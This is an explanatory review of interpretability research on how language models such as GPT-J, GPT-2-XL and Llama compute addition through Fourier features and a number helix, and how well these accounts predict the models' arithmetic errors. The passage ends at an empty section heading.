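# Arithmetic mechanisms in language models and the errors they predict

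## How language models process sums, and what counts as predicting an error

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text. Nobody programs it to add, yet models trained on ordinary text can complete "36+59=" with "95", though they get some other sums wrong. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, which studies what trained networks compute internally, have examined addition closely. Every sum has a known correct answer, but a network could reach it in several ways, such as a memorised table, the school method or a collection of rough rules. Some researchers have proposed that models represent numbers as waves or as points on a helix. Others argue that models combine many crude rules, or that they handle each column of digits separately. Any such account should imply something about a model's wrong answers as well as its right ones. Checking those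 implications requires some knowledge of the mechanisms and a standard for what counts as a prediction.

### From "36+59=" to "95"

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which first split their input into tokens, units from a fixed vocabulary. GPT-J, an open model from 2021 with 6 billion parameters, has a single token for each whole number from 0 to 361 (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025, *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*). It therefore receives "36+59=" as four tokens, "36", "+", "59" and "=".

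The model turns each token into a vector, a list of 4,096 numbers in GPT-J, and passes the vectors through a stack of 28 layers. Each layer adds something to the vector at every position. The running total at one position has the name residual stream, and its bookkeeping is simple:

$$h_i^{l} = h_i^{l-1} + a_i^{l} + m_i^{l}$$

Here $h_i^{l}$ is the state at position $i$ after layer $l$, $a_i^{l}$ is what the attention part of the layer adds, and $m_i^{l}$ is what the feed-forward part, or MLP, adds. Attention consists of several heads, each of which can copy information only from earlier positions, so the state at "36" can't contain anything about 59. The MLP works on one position at a time. It multiplies the state by a matrix to get one number per neuron (16,384 neurons per layer in GPT-J) and applies a nonlinear function to each number. Each neuron then adds its own fixed vector, scaled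 by the result, to the residual stream.

Kantamneni and Tegmark traced how GPT-J computes a sum. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, carry information about the two operands to the position of "=". MLPs in layers 14 to 18 combine it there, and MLPs in layers 19 to 27 mostly convert the result into scores for possible answers. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) found a similar sequence in Llama 3 8B, an open Meta model from 2024. Its first MLP processes the operand tokens, a few heads copy the results to the final position, and the middle and late MLPs raise the score of the right answer.

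The last step, unembedding, converts the final state at "=" into a logit for every token in the vocabulary. A formula then turns the logits into probabilities, and a token whose logit is one higher than another's is about 2.7 times as likely. The model prints the token with the highest logit. No later step checks the sum, so if "85" has the highest logit instead of the correct "95", the model prints 85. Each run through the network yields one token. Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026) explain in *PatchLens* that, for a longer answer, the software appends that token to the input and runs the model again.

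### Whether "147" is one token or three

The tokeniser, the fixed program that splits text into tokens, determines how much of an answer the model has to produce per run. *Modular Arithmetic* (Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2025) compares how two models process "347+231=". Llama 3 receives it as four tokens and has to produce "578" in a single run. Gemma 2, a Google model from 2024, receives it as eight tokens and can produce only the "5" in its first run, so it can leave the other digits for later runs. Baeumel and colleagues conclude that the two models learn different tasks in training.

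Whether a model uses digit tokens or whole-number tokens affects the errors it can make. To answer "36+59=" correctly, a model with digit tokens has to begin with "9". The tens digits add up to 8 and 6+9 carries 1, so the model has to work out the carry before it writes the units digit. A model with whole-number tokens chooses among complete answers, so a single wrong choice can produce 85, which has the correct units digit.

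Language models differ in how they split numbers into tokens. PaLM, the early Llama models and Qwen use single-digit tokens, according to Dutulescu, Ruseti and Dascalu (2026), in *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models*. Newer Llama models and the latest open GPT models have a token for every number of one, two or three digits. Dutulescu and colleagues also cite controlled experiments by other researchers in which models with single-digit tokens were consistently better at arithmetic.

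Tokenisation can also misalign the digits of numbers longer than three digits. In *Tokenization counts*, Singh and Strouse (2024) studied the March 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, whose tokeniser cuts long numbers into three-digit chunks starting from the left. It cuts the operand 8302080 into 830, 208 and 0, and the eight-digit answer 11831536 into 118, 315 and 36, so the chunks of the answer cover different decimal places from those of the operand. Adding commas makes the cuts start from the right, which restores the alignment. On sums of seven- to nine-digit numbers, commas raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 75.6% to 97.8% and GPT-4's from 84.4% to 98.9%. Other separators, such as "#", worked about as well, so familiarity with the comma format is unlikely to explain the improvement.

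Singh and Strouse then noticed that GPT-3.5 seemed to fail when the answer was longer than both operands, and they tested this on 1,300 new problems with controlled lengths. When the answer was the same length as one of the operands, the model made 56 errors in 900 problems. When the answer was longer than both, accuracy fell to 8.25%. Apart from a few malformed replies, the wrong answers in this second group always had the first three digits right and the fourth wrong. Accuracy showed no trend with the number of carries.

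Tokenisation also affects what a model learns internally. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) trained models on six-digit addition with two tokenisers. Models learned number codes that revealed the remainder after division by 2, 5 or 10 when the tokeniser used three-digit chunks, but not when it encoded most six-digit numbers as single tokens. The tokeniser doesn't fully determine what a model learns, though. Baeumel and colleagues found separate groups of neurons for units, tens and hundreds even in models that receive "347" as one token.

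### Methods for looking inside

The logit lens applies the unembedding step to an intermediate layer's state, as though that layer were the last, and lists the highest-scoring tokens. Lincroft and colleagues warn that later layers may overwrite a token that scores highest at layer 10, and that information the model depends on may never appear as a high-scoring token.

A probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains to read some quantity from a model's internal state. Nikankin and colleagues trained probes to read the answer to a sum in Llama 3 8B, and the probes succeeded only at the final position and from layer 16 onwards. A probe can show that information is present without showing that the model uses it, a limitation that *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) stresses.

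Ablation and activation patching interfere with the computation. Ablation sets a component's output to zero, or to its average over many prompts, and the researcher looks at what breaks. Patching replaces the output with its value from a different prompt. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, describe a procedure that, for this sum, would run as follows:

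1. Run the model on "36+52=" and save the internal state at some layer and position.
2. Run it on "36+59=", but overwrite the same layer and position with the saved state.
3. Compare the logits for 88 and 95, then repeat for every layer and position of interest.

If the answer moves from 95 towards 88, the overwritten state carried information about the second operand. Copying a component's state from a run that gives the right answer into one that doesn't tests whether the component is sufficient to restore the answer, while copying the opposite way tests whether it is necessary. These tests can give different results because, if two components do the same job, corrupting either one alone doesn't change the answer.

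All of this requires access to a model's internal values. Kantamneni and Tegmark, Nikankin and colleagues, and Baeumel and colleagues worked on open models released between 2021 and 2024. Singh and Strouse used OpenAI's public interface, so they could only vary the input and read the output.

Heimersheim and Nanda warn that a patching result applies only to the kind of prompt the researcher used. In the arithmetic work, those prompts were mostly sums that the model answers correctly. Kantamneni and Tegmark and Nikankin and colleagues both restricted their patching to such sums to reduce noise. This is a sensible way to study how a model reaches correct answers, but it leaves open whether the same account covers its errors. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) gives some reason to doubt that it does. The paper tested circuits, the subsets of components that researchers hold responsible for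 a task, on errors that models make naturally. The hand-built circuits it tested, and most of those extracted by automated methods, preserved most of the correct behaviour but accounted poorly for the errors.

### Four grades of prediction

Researchers make four different claims about errors, and it's easy to take one for another.

After-the-fact explanation (grade a) starts from errors that someone has already counted. Kantamneni and Tegmark saw that most of GPT-J's wrong numerical answers miss by exactly ten, and then looked for a cause. They tested and rejected one candidate before keeping another, so the search was somewhat rigorous. But they already knew the pattern, and they might have explained a different one just as easily.

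Predicting the error type (grade b) means stating how wrong answers will differ from right ones before anyone counts the errors. Suppose a model stores the last digit of a sum and its rough size in separate parts of its state. If the size part is faulty, the last digit should still be correct, so for "36+59=" we should expect 85 or 105 more often than 94.

Predicting the error location (grade c) means naming the operand pairs that will fail, on inputs not used to build the account. These could be pairs that the researcher set aside, longer operands, or a different wording of the prompt. Holding out data is not enough by itself to meet this grade. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted their number code on 80% of the operand values and patched with the other 20%. This fairly tests the code on new numbers but does not identify which sums GPT-J gets wrong.

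Predicting the effect of damage (grade d) means stating what will happen when a researcher breaks or swaps a component. While a model processed "347+231=", Baeumel and colleagues replaced the values of neurons they had linked to the units digit with values from "261+512=". If their account is right, the answer should change from 578 to 573, with only the last digit coming from the other sum. Swaps of this kind often produced the expected number. Nikankin and colleagues silenced neurons that respond to a given numerical pattern. As they had expected, this harmed the model's answers more on average for sums that fit the pattern than for sums that didn't.

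Correctly predicting the errors a model makes when a component is damaged is good evidence about what that component does. It is much weaker evidence about ordinary errors, because an undamaged model may fail for reasons unrelated to the component. Prediction can also succeed without a causal explanation. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) reports that, for a simple bracket-matching language, internal structures predicted which rule a model would follow on unfamiliar inputs, even where the model's use of the rule did not rely on those structures. The paper also notes that interpretability researchers rarely test their accounts on unseen inputs. *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (Huang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) gives causal accounts more support. Across tasks from symbol manipulation to instruction following,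 the features that best predicted correctness on unfamiliar inputs were those with a distinctive causal role. Taken together, I think the two papers suggest that causal evidence helps locate predictive features but can't replace testing their predictions.

### Why location is the hard part

GPT-J correctly answers 80.5% of the 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, which leaves 1,950 errors. A claim such as "most wrong numbers are off by ten" describes those errors as a group, and it can be true whether or not 36+59 is one of them. A location predictor has to predict, for each of the 10,000 sums, whether GPT-J will get it wrong.

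Precision is the share of the sums a predictor marks as failures that the model gets wrong. Recall is the share of the model's 1,950 errors that the predictor marks. A predictor that marks 1,000 sums, 600 of them errors, has a precision of 60% and a recall of 31%. Marking sums at random gives a precision of about 19.5%, and marking every sum gives the same precision with perfect recall. Plain accuracy is nearly useless for judging a predictor here, because marking no sums is correct for about 80.5% of them but finds no errors.

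Beating chance is not enough, because a simple rule about large operands could do that too. Kantamneni and Tegmark report that all three of their models (GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B) struggle when the operands are large. This suggests a rule that doesn't require examining the model's internals: expect failure when the sum is 137 or more. The rule marks 1,953 of the 10,000 sums, almost exactly the number of errors. If, for illustration, 1,000 of the errors fell in that region, the rule's precision and recall would both be about 51%. An account of GPT-J's internals that marked as many sums and scored 51% would add nothing to this rule. To improve on it, the account would have to identify errors among the small operands or successes among the large ones.

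Simple rules can predict errors very well. On the 1,300 problems that Singh and Strouse gave GPT-3.5, the rule "fails when the answer is longer than both operands" flags 400 sums, of which 367 are errors, and misses 56 other errors, so its precision is 92% and its recall is 87%. The rule uses only the lengths of the numbers, and it counts as predicting where errors occur because Singh and Strouse checked it on fresh problems.

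Errors are harder to predict in more accurate models. Llama 3.1 8B gets 98.0% of the same 10,000 sums right, making about 200 errors. A detector that catches 80% of a model's errors and wrongly flags 10% of its correct answers would have a precision of 66% on GPT-J. On Llama 3.1 8B, it would flag 160 errors along with 980 correct answers, a precision of 14%. Huang and colleagues score their predictors with AUC-ROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. That measure doesn't depend on how rare errors are, so the detector would get the same result on both models.

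## Fourier features: an approximate size combined with an exact remainder

Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, proposed that language models add by combining waves, and later accounts, including the helix, start from the same waves. Earlier work had found wave patterns in small networks trained on modular arithmetic, where totals wrap around like the hours on a clock. Zhou and colleagues found them in a model that had learned from ordinary text and was doing ordinary addition. On their account, some parts of the model estimate the size of the answer, while others work out its remainders after division by 2, 5 and 10. The remainder after division by 10 is the last digit, so for 15+93 some parts favour numbers near 108 and others favour numbers that end in 8.

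Zhou and colleagues ran most of their experiments on GPT-2-XL, an OpenAI model from 2019 with 1.5 billion parameters and 48 layers. The largest number it represents as one token is 520, so they used operands from 0 to 260 to keep every operand and answer to a single token. They fine-tuned (further trained) the model on 27,400 sums in five wordings, such as "Put together 15 and 93". It then answered 99.74% of 3,420 unseen sums correctly, getting about nine wrong.

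### How waves add up to 108

Zhou and colleagues applied the logit lens to every layer. Between layers 20 and 30, the top-scoring number was rarely right but was often within ten of the right answer, so the model wasn't recalling the sum in one step. They then unembedded the output of each attention and MLP block separately to measure how much that block raised or lowered the score of each possible answer. For 15+93, the MLP in layer 33 raised the scores of all the even numbers, and the MLP in layer 45 produced a pattern that repeated every ten numbers. Nearly all the attention blocks produced similar repeating patterns. Most of the MLPs also raised the scores of numbers close to the correct answer, 108.

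A discrete Fourier transform rewrites a list of scores as a sum of waves, here with periods of 520, 260, 173.3 and so on down to 2. It can do this for any list, so the presence of waves is not itself a finding. Among the short waves, Zhou and colleagues found a handful that were far stronger than the rest. Averaged over the test set, these had periods of about 2, 2.5, 5 and 10. Only every fifth whole number falls on a peak of the wave of period 2.5. The strong short waves appeared in both attention and MLP blocks, while strong long waves appeared only in the MLPs.

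A toy calculation shows how such waves can single out an answer. Take four waves of equal strength, with periods 2, 5, 10 and 520, and line each of them up so that it peaks at 108. The score of a candidate answer $n$ is then

$$S(n)=\sum_{T\in\{2,5,10,520\}}\cos\left(\frac{2\pi(n-108)}{T}\right)$$

| Candidate | Period 2 | Period 5 | Period 10 | Period 520 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 108 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
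| 109 | −1 | 0.309 | 0.809 | 1.000 | 1.118 |
| 110 | 1 | −0.809 | 0.309 | 1.000 | 1.500 |
| 113 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 0.998 | −0.002 |
| 118 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.993 | 3.993 |
| 208 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.355 | 3.355 |

The wave of period 10 can determine the last digit by itself, but only by a small margin. With just that wave and the long one, 109 would score 0.19 below 108. Adding the waves of period 2 and 5 widens the gap to 2.88, which is why a model might use several short waves even though one is enough in principle.

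Every short wave peaks at both 108 and 118, so their totals differ only because the long wave is 0.007 higher at 108. If these totals were logits, the model would be less than 1% more likely to output 108 than 118.

Using four waves of equal strength is a simplification, because a real model has more waves and their strengths differ. Zhou and colleagues found that the five strongest waves in GPT-2-XL's final scores were enough to pick out 108 in this sum. Waves of intermediate length would also help separate 108 from 118, which nearly tie. A wave of period 100 puts 108 ahead by 0.19, and one of period 20 puts it ahead by 2, although the period-20 wave can't tell 108 from 128. But no choice of strengths for the waves of period 2, 5 and 10 can separate two numbers that differ by ten.

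The size estimate is also harder to get right than the remainder. Zhou and colleagues point out that placing the peak of a period-520 wave exactly is like choosing among 520 classes, whereas placing a period-2 wave is a choice between odd and even. When they kept only the period-2 wave in GPT-2-XL, the answer was correctly odd or even in 99.59% of cases. When they kept only the period-520 wave, the answer was wrong more than 96% of the time, though the answers formed a bell curve around the right number.

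Suppose the long wave in the toy case peaks at 114 instead of 108, while the short waves stay in place. The long wave's peak is now closer to 118 than to 108, so the answer becomes 118. Shifting the peak by less than 5 leaves the answer correct, a shift between 5 and 15 gives an error of exactly ten, and one between 15 and 25 gives an error of twenty. Under this account, wrong answers should usually keep the correct last digit, and errors of small multiples of ten should be more common than errors of large ones.

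### Removing the waves from GPT-2-XL

Zhou and colleagues tested whether GPT-2-XL depends on these waves by filtering them out. Their filter replaces a block's output with the nearest vector whose effect on the number scores contains none of the unwanted waves. They counted waves with a period of 10.4 or less as high frequency and longer ones as low frequency. They filtered the attention blocks, the MLPs or both, and measured accuracy on the 3,420 test sums.

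| Filtered blocks | Accuracy without low frequencies | Accuracy without high frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 99.12% | 78.36% |
| MLPs | 35.89% | 98.10% |
| Both | 5.94% | 27.08% |

The MLPs evidently supply most of the size estimate and attention most of the remainder, but their roles overlap. Removing the low frequencies from attention alone barely lowers accuracy. Removing them from the MLPs alone lowers it to 35.89%, and removing them from both lowers it to 5.94%. Zhou and colleagues credited only the MLPs with the size estimate in their preprint, but said in the conference version that attention contributes too.

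The filtered models also made the kinds of mistakes the mechanism implies. Without low frequencies in the MLPs, GPT-2-XL got about 2,190 sums wrong, and its answers were off by multiples of ten, such as 10, 50 and 100, so the last digit was still correct. Without high frequencies in attention, it got about 740 wrong and was always off by less than 6. Zhou and colleagues present these results as agreeing with their mechanism but don't mention predicting them beforehand. Still, other results would be hard to reconcile with the mechanism. In the toy case, removing the long wave gives 108, 118, 158 and 208 the same score of 3, and removing the short waves gives 108 and 109 almost the same score.

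The filter itself partly guarantees that the misses are multiples of ten, because it removes every long wave from the MLPs' contribution to the scores, and the strong waves that remain there all repeat every ten numbers. The result is informative because these remaining waves pointed to the right last digit and attention couldn't make up for the missing size estimate. The account doesn't explain why the misses were 50 or 100 rather than, say, 30.

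Zhou and colleagues also trained copies of the network on the sums alone, without any earlier training on text. The GPT-2-XL copy reached 94.44%, with about 190 mistakes. Its outputs contained no strong short waves, and every answer was within 2 of the correct one, with many off by one. This fits the account, which associates small mistakes with a lack of short waves. I'd weigh this result more heavily than the filtering for predicting errors, because this model was intact.

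The missing waves seem to come from the number embeddings, the vectors a model first turns its number tokens into. When Zhou and colleagues trained GPT-2-small, a much smaller network, from scratch, it reached only 53.95% accuracy. When they gave it a pretrained model's embeddings and kept those fixed, it reached 100% in each of five runs. For the conference version, they checked its outputs and found the short waves again.

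Training from scratch doesn't always give the same result, however. *Convergent Evolution* trained 300-million-parameter transformers on sums in which every operand and answer was a single token, and the number codes varied with the training algorithm and the random starting point. With AdamW, a common algorithm, the network learned to solve new sums from only one of two starting points. The off-by-one errors of the scratch-trained GPT-2-XL may therefore be due as much to that particular training run as to training without text.

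### Wrong answers with the right last digit

Fine-tuned GPT-2-XL makes too few mistakes of its own to show a pattern, so Zhou and colleagues tested other models. They gave GPT-J and Phi-2, a Microsoft model with 2.7 billion parameters, four worked examples before each sum, and gave GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Google's PaLM-2 none. Wrong answers were off by a multiple of ten in 93% of cases for GPT-J, 73% for Phi-2, 87% for PaLM-2 and 100% for both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Random wrong answers would be off by a multiple of ten about 10% of the time.

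Zhou and colleagues do not report the five models' accuracy or how many errors each percentage is based on. GPT-J probably made hundreds of errors, because it missed about a fifth of even the two-digit sums that Kantamneni and Tegmark gave it. The figures of 100% are more doubtful, since GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 may have made very few errors on sums this small. If a model made $k$ errors and all were multiples of ten, the lowest true share of such errors consistent with that result at the 5% level is $0.05^{1/k}$, which is 37% for three errors, 74% for ten and about 90% for thirty.

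It's also unclear whether Zhou and colleagues predicted this pattern before they saw it. Their paper presents the percentages near the end, as evidence that the wave account extends to other models. The slides for their talk open with the same percentages, as an unusual pattern that needs explaining. A talk need not follow the order of discovery, but neither document includes a prediction made before the errors were counted. The natural errors are therefore consistent with the account but did not test it, and the account doesn't explain the 27% of Phi-2's errors that are not multiples of ten.

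Zhou and colleagues couldn't examine the internal states of the closed models, but they infer from the similar errors that Fourier features probably play a critical role there too. This inference is weak, because any mistake confined to the tens digit also gives an error that is a multiple of ten. Someone who adds 36 and 59 on paper and forgets to carry the 1 writes 85, which is off by ten, without using Fourier features. The conclusion may still be true, since Anthropic's researchers later described one path for rough size and another for the last digit inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, but the error percentages can't establish it for GPT-4.

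A finer count of the errors could help to separate the two explanations:

- **Carries.** A forgotten carry from the units column needs a carry to forget, and only 45 of the 100 possible pairs of last digits produce one. A misplaced size wave could spoil any sum.
- **Direction.** Forgetting a carry always makes the answer too low, while the size wave can be off in either direction.
- **Number of wrong digits.** For 15+93, the answers 98 and 118 are equally far from 108, so the size wave treats them alike. A method that works digit by digit needs one wrong digit to produce 118 and two to produce 98.

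Zhou and colleagues publish only the overall shares, which don't allow any of these comparisons.

### Evidence from newer models

*Convergent Evolution* (April 2026), whose authors include all four from the 2024 paper, reports the same strong waves, with periods of 2, 5 and 10, in the number embeddings of much newer models, including Llama 4, DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS. It also reports them in GloVe, an older table of word vectors, and even in a plain count of how often each number occurs in text. A frequency count can't do arithmetic, so strong waves alone don't show that a model has learned anything about remainders.

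A construction from the paper makes this concrete. Give each number from 0 to 999 a position on a line, using its last digit and the number of complete tens it contains:

$$e(n) = A\,(n \bmod 10) + B\,\lfloor n/10 \rfloor$$

With $A=5$ and $B=0.03$, the numbers 13 and 23 are at 15.03 and 15.06, while 14 is at 20.03. All numbers ending in 3 are close together, and a linear probe can read off the last digit. With $B=50$, 13 moves to 65 and 23 to 115, while 12 and 14 are at 60 and 70. 13 now lies between numbers with other last digits, and no linear probe can get more than 10.9% right, where guessing gets 10%. Yet the total strength of the waves that repeat every ten numbers is the same in both cases, because it depends only on $A$.

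The same thing happens in trained networks. *Convergent Evolution* trained a transformer and an LSTM, an older kind of network, on the same text. The LSTM's embeddings had stronger period-10 waves than the transformer's, but probes couldn't read remainders from them better than chance. The paper calls it "unreliable" to infer from strong waves that a model has learned remainders, and it cites the 2024 paper as an example of work that did so.

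This criticism weakens the evidence from embeddings and from the outputs of GPT-J and Phi-2, where Zhou and colleagues looked for waves but didn't filter them out. It doesn't weaken the evidence from GPT-2-XL, where filtering changed the answers. Pretrained GPT-2-XL also passes the stricter test. On a scale where 0 is guessing and 100 is perfect, linear probes on its embeddings scored 99.8 for remainders after division by 2, 98.4 for 5 and 99.4 for 10. DeepSeek-V3, with 671 billion parameters, scored at least 99.8 on all three. Much the same group, Zhou, Fu and colleagues, has since built the waves into a model's number embeddings in *FoNE*. They argue that ordinary embeddings mainly reflect how often a number appears in text.

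None of this shows that newer models use the waves when they add. The most direct evidence that they do comes from a study of Llama 3.1 8B, *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026). The researchers trained probes to find waves of every period up to 150 in the model's internal state as it added numbers from 1 to 100. They could reliably recover only periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100.

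Feucht and colleagues then found 28 neurons in the MLP of layer 18, about 0.2% of that layer, which fall into groups by period. Zeroing these 28 cut addition accuracy from 95% to 24%, while zeroing all the other neurons in the layer instead cut it only to 86%. They could also change the answer by pushing the waves towards a different total, but only after amplifying the waves tenfold. They take this as a sign that the waves may not fully control what later layers do.

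Fourier features also matter in Llama, although attention and MLPs seem to split the computation differently. MLP neurons compute the remainder in Llama, whereas attention supplied most of it in GPT-2-XL. Feucht and colleagues caution that their mechanism may not extend to other models.

Two of their results closely resemble the toy case. Two of the 28 neurons track whether the total is odd or even. When Feucht and colleagues silenced only those two, probability moved from the right answer to neighbours of the wrong parity, as it would for 109 if the wave of period 2 disappeared. They also copied the internal state from the question "what is six months after August?" into an ordinary sum. Llama answered 14, as expected since August is the eighth month, but the probability of 114 also rose and sometimes exceeded that of 14. Every period on their list divides 100, so waves with these periods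 give 14 and 114 the same score. Feucht and colleagues suggest that the model doesn't represent the hundreds digit there because questions about months never require it.

Off-by-ten errors depend on the model having no wave that distinguishes 108 from 118. A wave of period 3 would do so, lowering the score of 118 by 1.5 in the toy case, and the smallest error the short waves couldn't detect would then be thirty. *Convergent Evolution* found that remainders after division by 3 can be read almost perfectly from the embeddings of Llama 3 8B, but period 3 is not among the periods that Feucht and colleagues recovered from sums in Llama 3.1 8B. Remainders after division by 3, 7 and 9 can also be read from DeepSeek-V3's embeddings. If the model uses these remainders when it adds, its errors should be multiples of ten less often than GPT-J's. Neither paper tests this or repeats the count of errors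 that are multiples of ten on a newer model.

### Which sums go wrong

The wave account is much less useful for predicting which sums a model will get wrong. In the toy case, a candidate's score depends only on its distance from the correct answer, so replacing 15+93 with 240+250 changes nothing in the table except the labels, which shift from 108 to 490. No sum is more error-prone than another. To predict which sums fail, the account would have to explain why the model misplaces the size wave for some pairs of operands and not others, and it doesn't.

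To test whether errors in the size wave predict GPT-J's wrong answers, a researcher could read the wave's position from the model's internal state on each sum, mark the sums where it lies more than 5 from the true total, and compare them with the sums GPT-J gets wrong. Zhou and colleagues report no such test. They study the waves in detail in GPT-2-XL, which makes only about nine mistakes. GPT-J and Phi-2 make many more, but their waves are described only as averages over the whole test set.

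Feucht and colleagues come closest to showing where the errors occur. When they kept only the 28 neurons in layer 18, the fall from 95% to 86% came mostly from sums in which both operands were large. They suspect that their selection missed some neurons with long periods. They noticed the pattern with large operands afterwards, and in a damaged model, but it suggests the hypothesis that the long waves are less dependable for large operands, where undamaged models struggle too. Neither Zhou and colleagues nor Feucht and colleagues tested whether the waves predict failures better than operand size alone does.

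## The number helix and off-by-ten errors in GPT-J

Kantamneni and Tegmark went further than Zhou and colleagues in studying GPT-J by combining the waves with a straight line into one explicit number code, which they call a helix, and proposing the steps by which GPT-J uses it to add. They also counted GPT-J's wrong answers and tried to explain why most of the wrong numbers are off by exactly ten. They have strong evidence for the code on two-digit operands, but much less for their explanation of the errors.

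### A line and four circles

Kantamneni and Tegmark ran GPT-J on the whole numbers up to 360 and recorded its internal state after the first layer. A Fourier transform of these states showed strong waves with periods of 2, 5 and 10. They then looked for the direction along which the states differ most from each other. For the numbers 0 to 99, a state's position along that direction rises almost in a straight line with the number. Their formula for the state at an operand $a$, just before layer $l$, combines both patterns:

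$$h_a^{l} = C\,B(a)^{\top}$$

$$B(a)=\left[a,\ \cos\frac{2\pi a}{T_1},\ \sin\frac{2\pi a}{T_1},\ \dots,\ \cos\frac{2\pi a}{T_4},\ \sin\frac{2\pi a}{T_4}\right],\qquad T=[2,5,10,100]$$

$B(a)$ is a list of nine numbers that depends only on $a$. The matrix $C$, which Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted by linear regression at each layer, converts that list into GPT-J's 4,096 numbers. Each cosine and sine pair places the operand on a circle. On the circle of period 10, the numbers 6, 16 and 26 share a point, so the position on that circle gives the last digit. On the circle of period 100, every number from 0 to 99 has its own point. One circle and one line together make a helix, and here four circles share a line. Whole numbers occupy only two points on the circle of period 2, because its sine term is zero for all of them.

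Kantamneni and Tegmark were wary of long waves, and chose a period of 100 partly because that wave was strong and partly because people write numbers in base ten. The evidence for the short waves is not entirely secure either, since the wave of period 2 stood out when they analysed 360 numbers and disappeared when they added one more. They call this Fourier analysis preliminary, so the case for the helix depends on the results of their interventions in the model.

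### Substituting the formula into GPT-J

Kantamneni and Tegmark used activation patching, but pasted in the state their formula gives rather than a real state from another run. For example, while GPT-J processes "21+59=", they overwrite the state at "21" with the formula's state for 36. If the formula captures what GPT-J uses, the logit of 95 should rise about as much as it does with the real state for 36. They averaged the rise over 100 pairs of prompts. As a benchmark, they also pasted in a version of the real state that kept only the nine directions with the most variation. The table shows the average rise at the best layer.

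| Task | Real state | Nine main directions | Helix formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a+b$ | 8.34 | 6.13 | 7.21 |
| $a-23$ | 7.45 | 6.16 | 7.05 |
| $a\times1.5$ | 7.86 | 6.65 | 5.16 |
| $a\div5$, rounded down | 5.48 | 5.24 | 4.55 |
| Remainder of $a\div2$ | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.11 |
| Solve $x-a=0$ | 6.70 | 4.77 | 4.56 |

For addition, the formula reproduces 86% of the real state's effect, and the benchmark reproduces 74%. The formula's lead is impressive because it has four fixed periods, whereas the benchmark takes its nine directions directly from the data. The circles without the line reach 82%, probably because the circle of period 100 already separates all the two-digit operands. A polynomial with as many terms reaches only 37%.

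The benchmark beats the formula on multiplication, division and the simple equation, so GPT-J's representation of numbers must contain structure that the helix leaves out. For addition, Kantamneni and Tegmark also found that deleting the helix directions from the operand's state damaged GPT-J's answers about as much as deleting the whole state.

### The Clock algorithm

Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that GPT-J adds in four steps:

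1. It represents $a$ and $b$ as helices at their own tokens.
2. A few attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy both helices to the final token.
3. MLPs in layers 14 to 18, helped by a few attention heads, turn them into the helix for $a+b$.
4. MLPs in layers 19 to 27, again with a few heads, read that helix and raise the logits of matching answers.

In step 3, GPT-J would add two angles on each circle. For 36+59:

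| Period | Angle of 36 | Angle of 59 | Total, less full turns | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | 180° | 180° | odd |
| 5 | 72° | 288° | 0° | multiple of 5 |
| 10 | 216° | 324° | 180° | ends in 5 |
| 100 | 129.6° | 212.4° | 342° | 95 |

Nanda and colleagues first described this method in 2023, in one-layer transformers they had trained on modular addition, and other researchers later named it the Clock algorithm. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) explains that such a network needs several circles because, with only one, the right answer scores only slightly higher than its neighbours, as in the toy case of the four waves.

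The evidence for the steps varies. Patching shows that the helix for $a+b$ describes the state at the final token well. With nine terms, it does better at some layers than the 27 directions with the most variation. For step 2, Kantamneni and Tegmark found that 20 of GPT-J's 448 attention heads account for 83.9% of the effect of all the heads. They classed 11 of the 20 as copying the operands' helices, five as passing the answer's helix to the logits, and four as doing some of both. GPT-J can complete 80% of the prompts using only 4,587 MLP neurons, about 1% of the total, with the rest held at their averages. The inputs to these neurons vary as waves in $a$, $b$ and $a+b$. Replacing the real inputs with fitted waves preserved roughly 75% of the performance.

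The least certain part is how the MLPs get from two helices to one. Adding angles normally requires an identity from trigonometry:

$$\cos(a+b)=\cos a\cos b-\sin a\sin b$$

On the circle of period 10, 36 has a cosine of −0.809 and a sine of −0.588, and 59 has a cosine of 0.809 and a sine of −0.588. The identity gives −0.654 − 0.346 = −1, the cosine of 180°, which is the angle for numbers ending in 5. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that GPT-J does something like this, but they could not isolate the step in the model. A neuron in GPT-J applies a fixed curve to a weighted sum, so it can't directly multiply two cosines. Many neurons together could approximate the product or reach the answer another way. Some one-layer networks add on circles by a different method, called the Pizza algorithm.

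The results are weaker for Llama 3.1 8B. Its operands fit the helix well, but the helix for $a+b$ fits its final-token state considerably less well than in GPT-J or Pythia-6.9B. Kantamneni and Tegmark think the cause may be Llama's gated MLPs, in which each neuron multiplies two quantities it reads from the state. In a post about the paper, they say that language models probably use several methods together. *Addition in Four Movements* (2025), a study of Llama 3 8B, makes a stronger claim, listing the Clock account as evidence that models follow an algorithm and not just patterns.

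Later work on Llama came closer to showing the missing step. Feucht and colleagues plotted what their 28 addition neurons contribute when Llama works out the time four hours after 18:00. For each of the periods 2, 5, 10 and 20, the contributions are arrows on a circle that add up to an arrow pointing at the position of 22. In questions about hours, days and months, about 17 of the 28 neurons read a different operand through each of their two inputs, so multiplying the inputs can combine the operands. For plain sums, all 28 read both operands through both inputs, and it is harder to see what each neuron multiplies. Goodfire, where many of these researchers work, calls the result "compelling, but incomplete" in *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, because steering the answer took such strong amplification.

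### Numbers outside the fit

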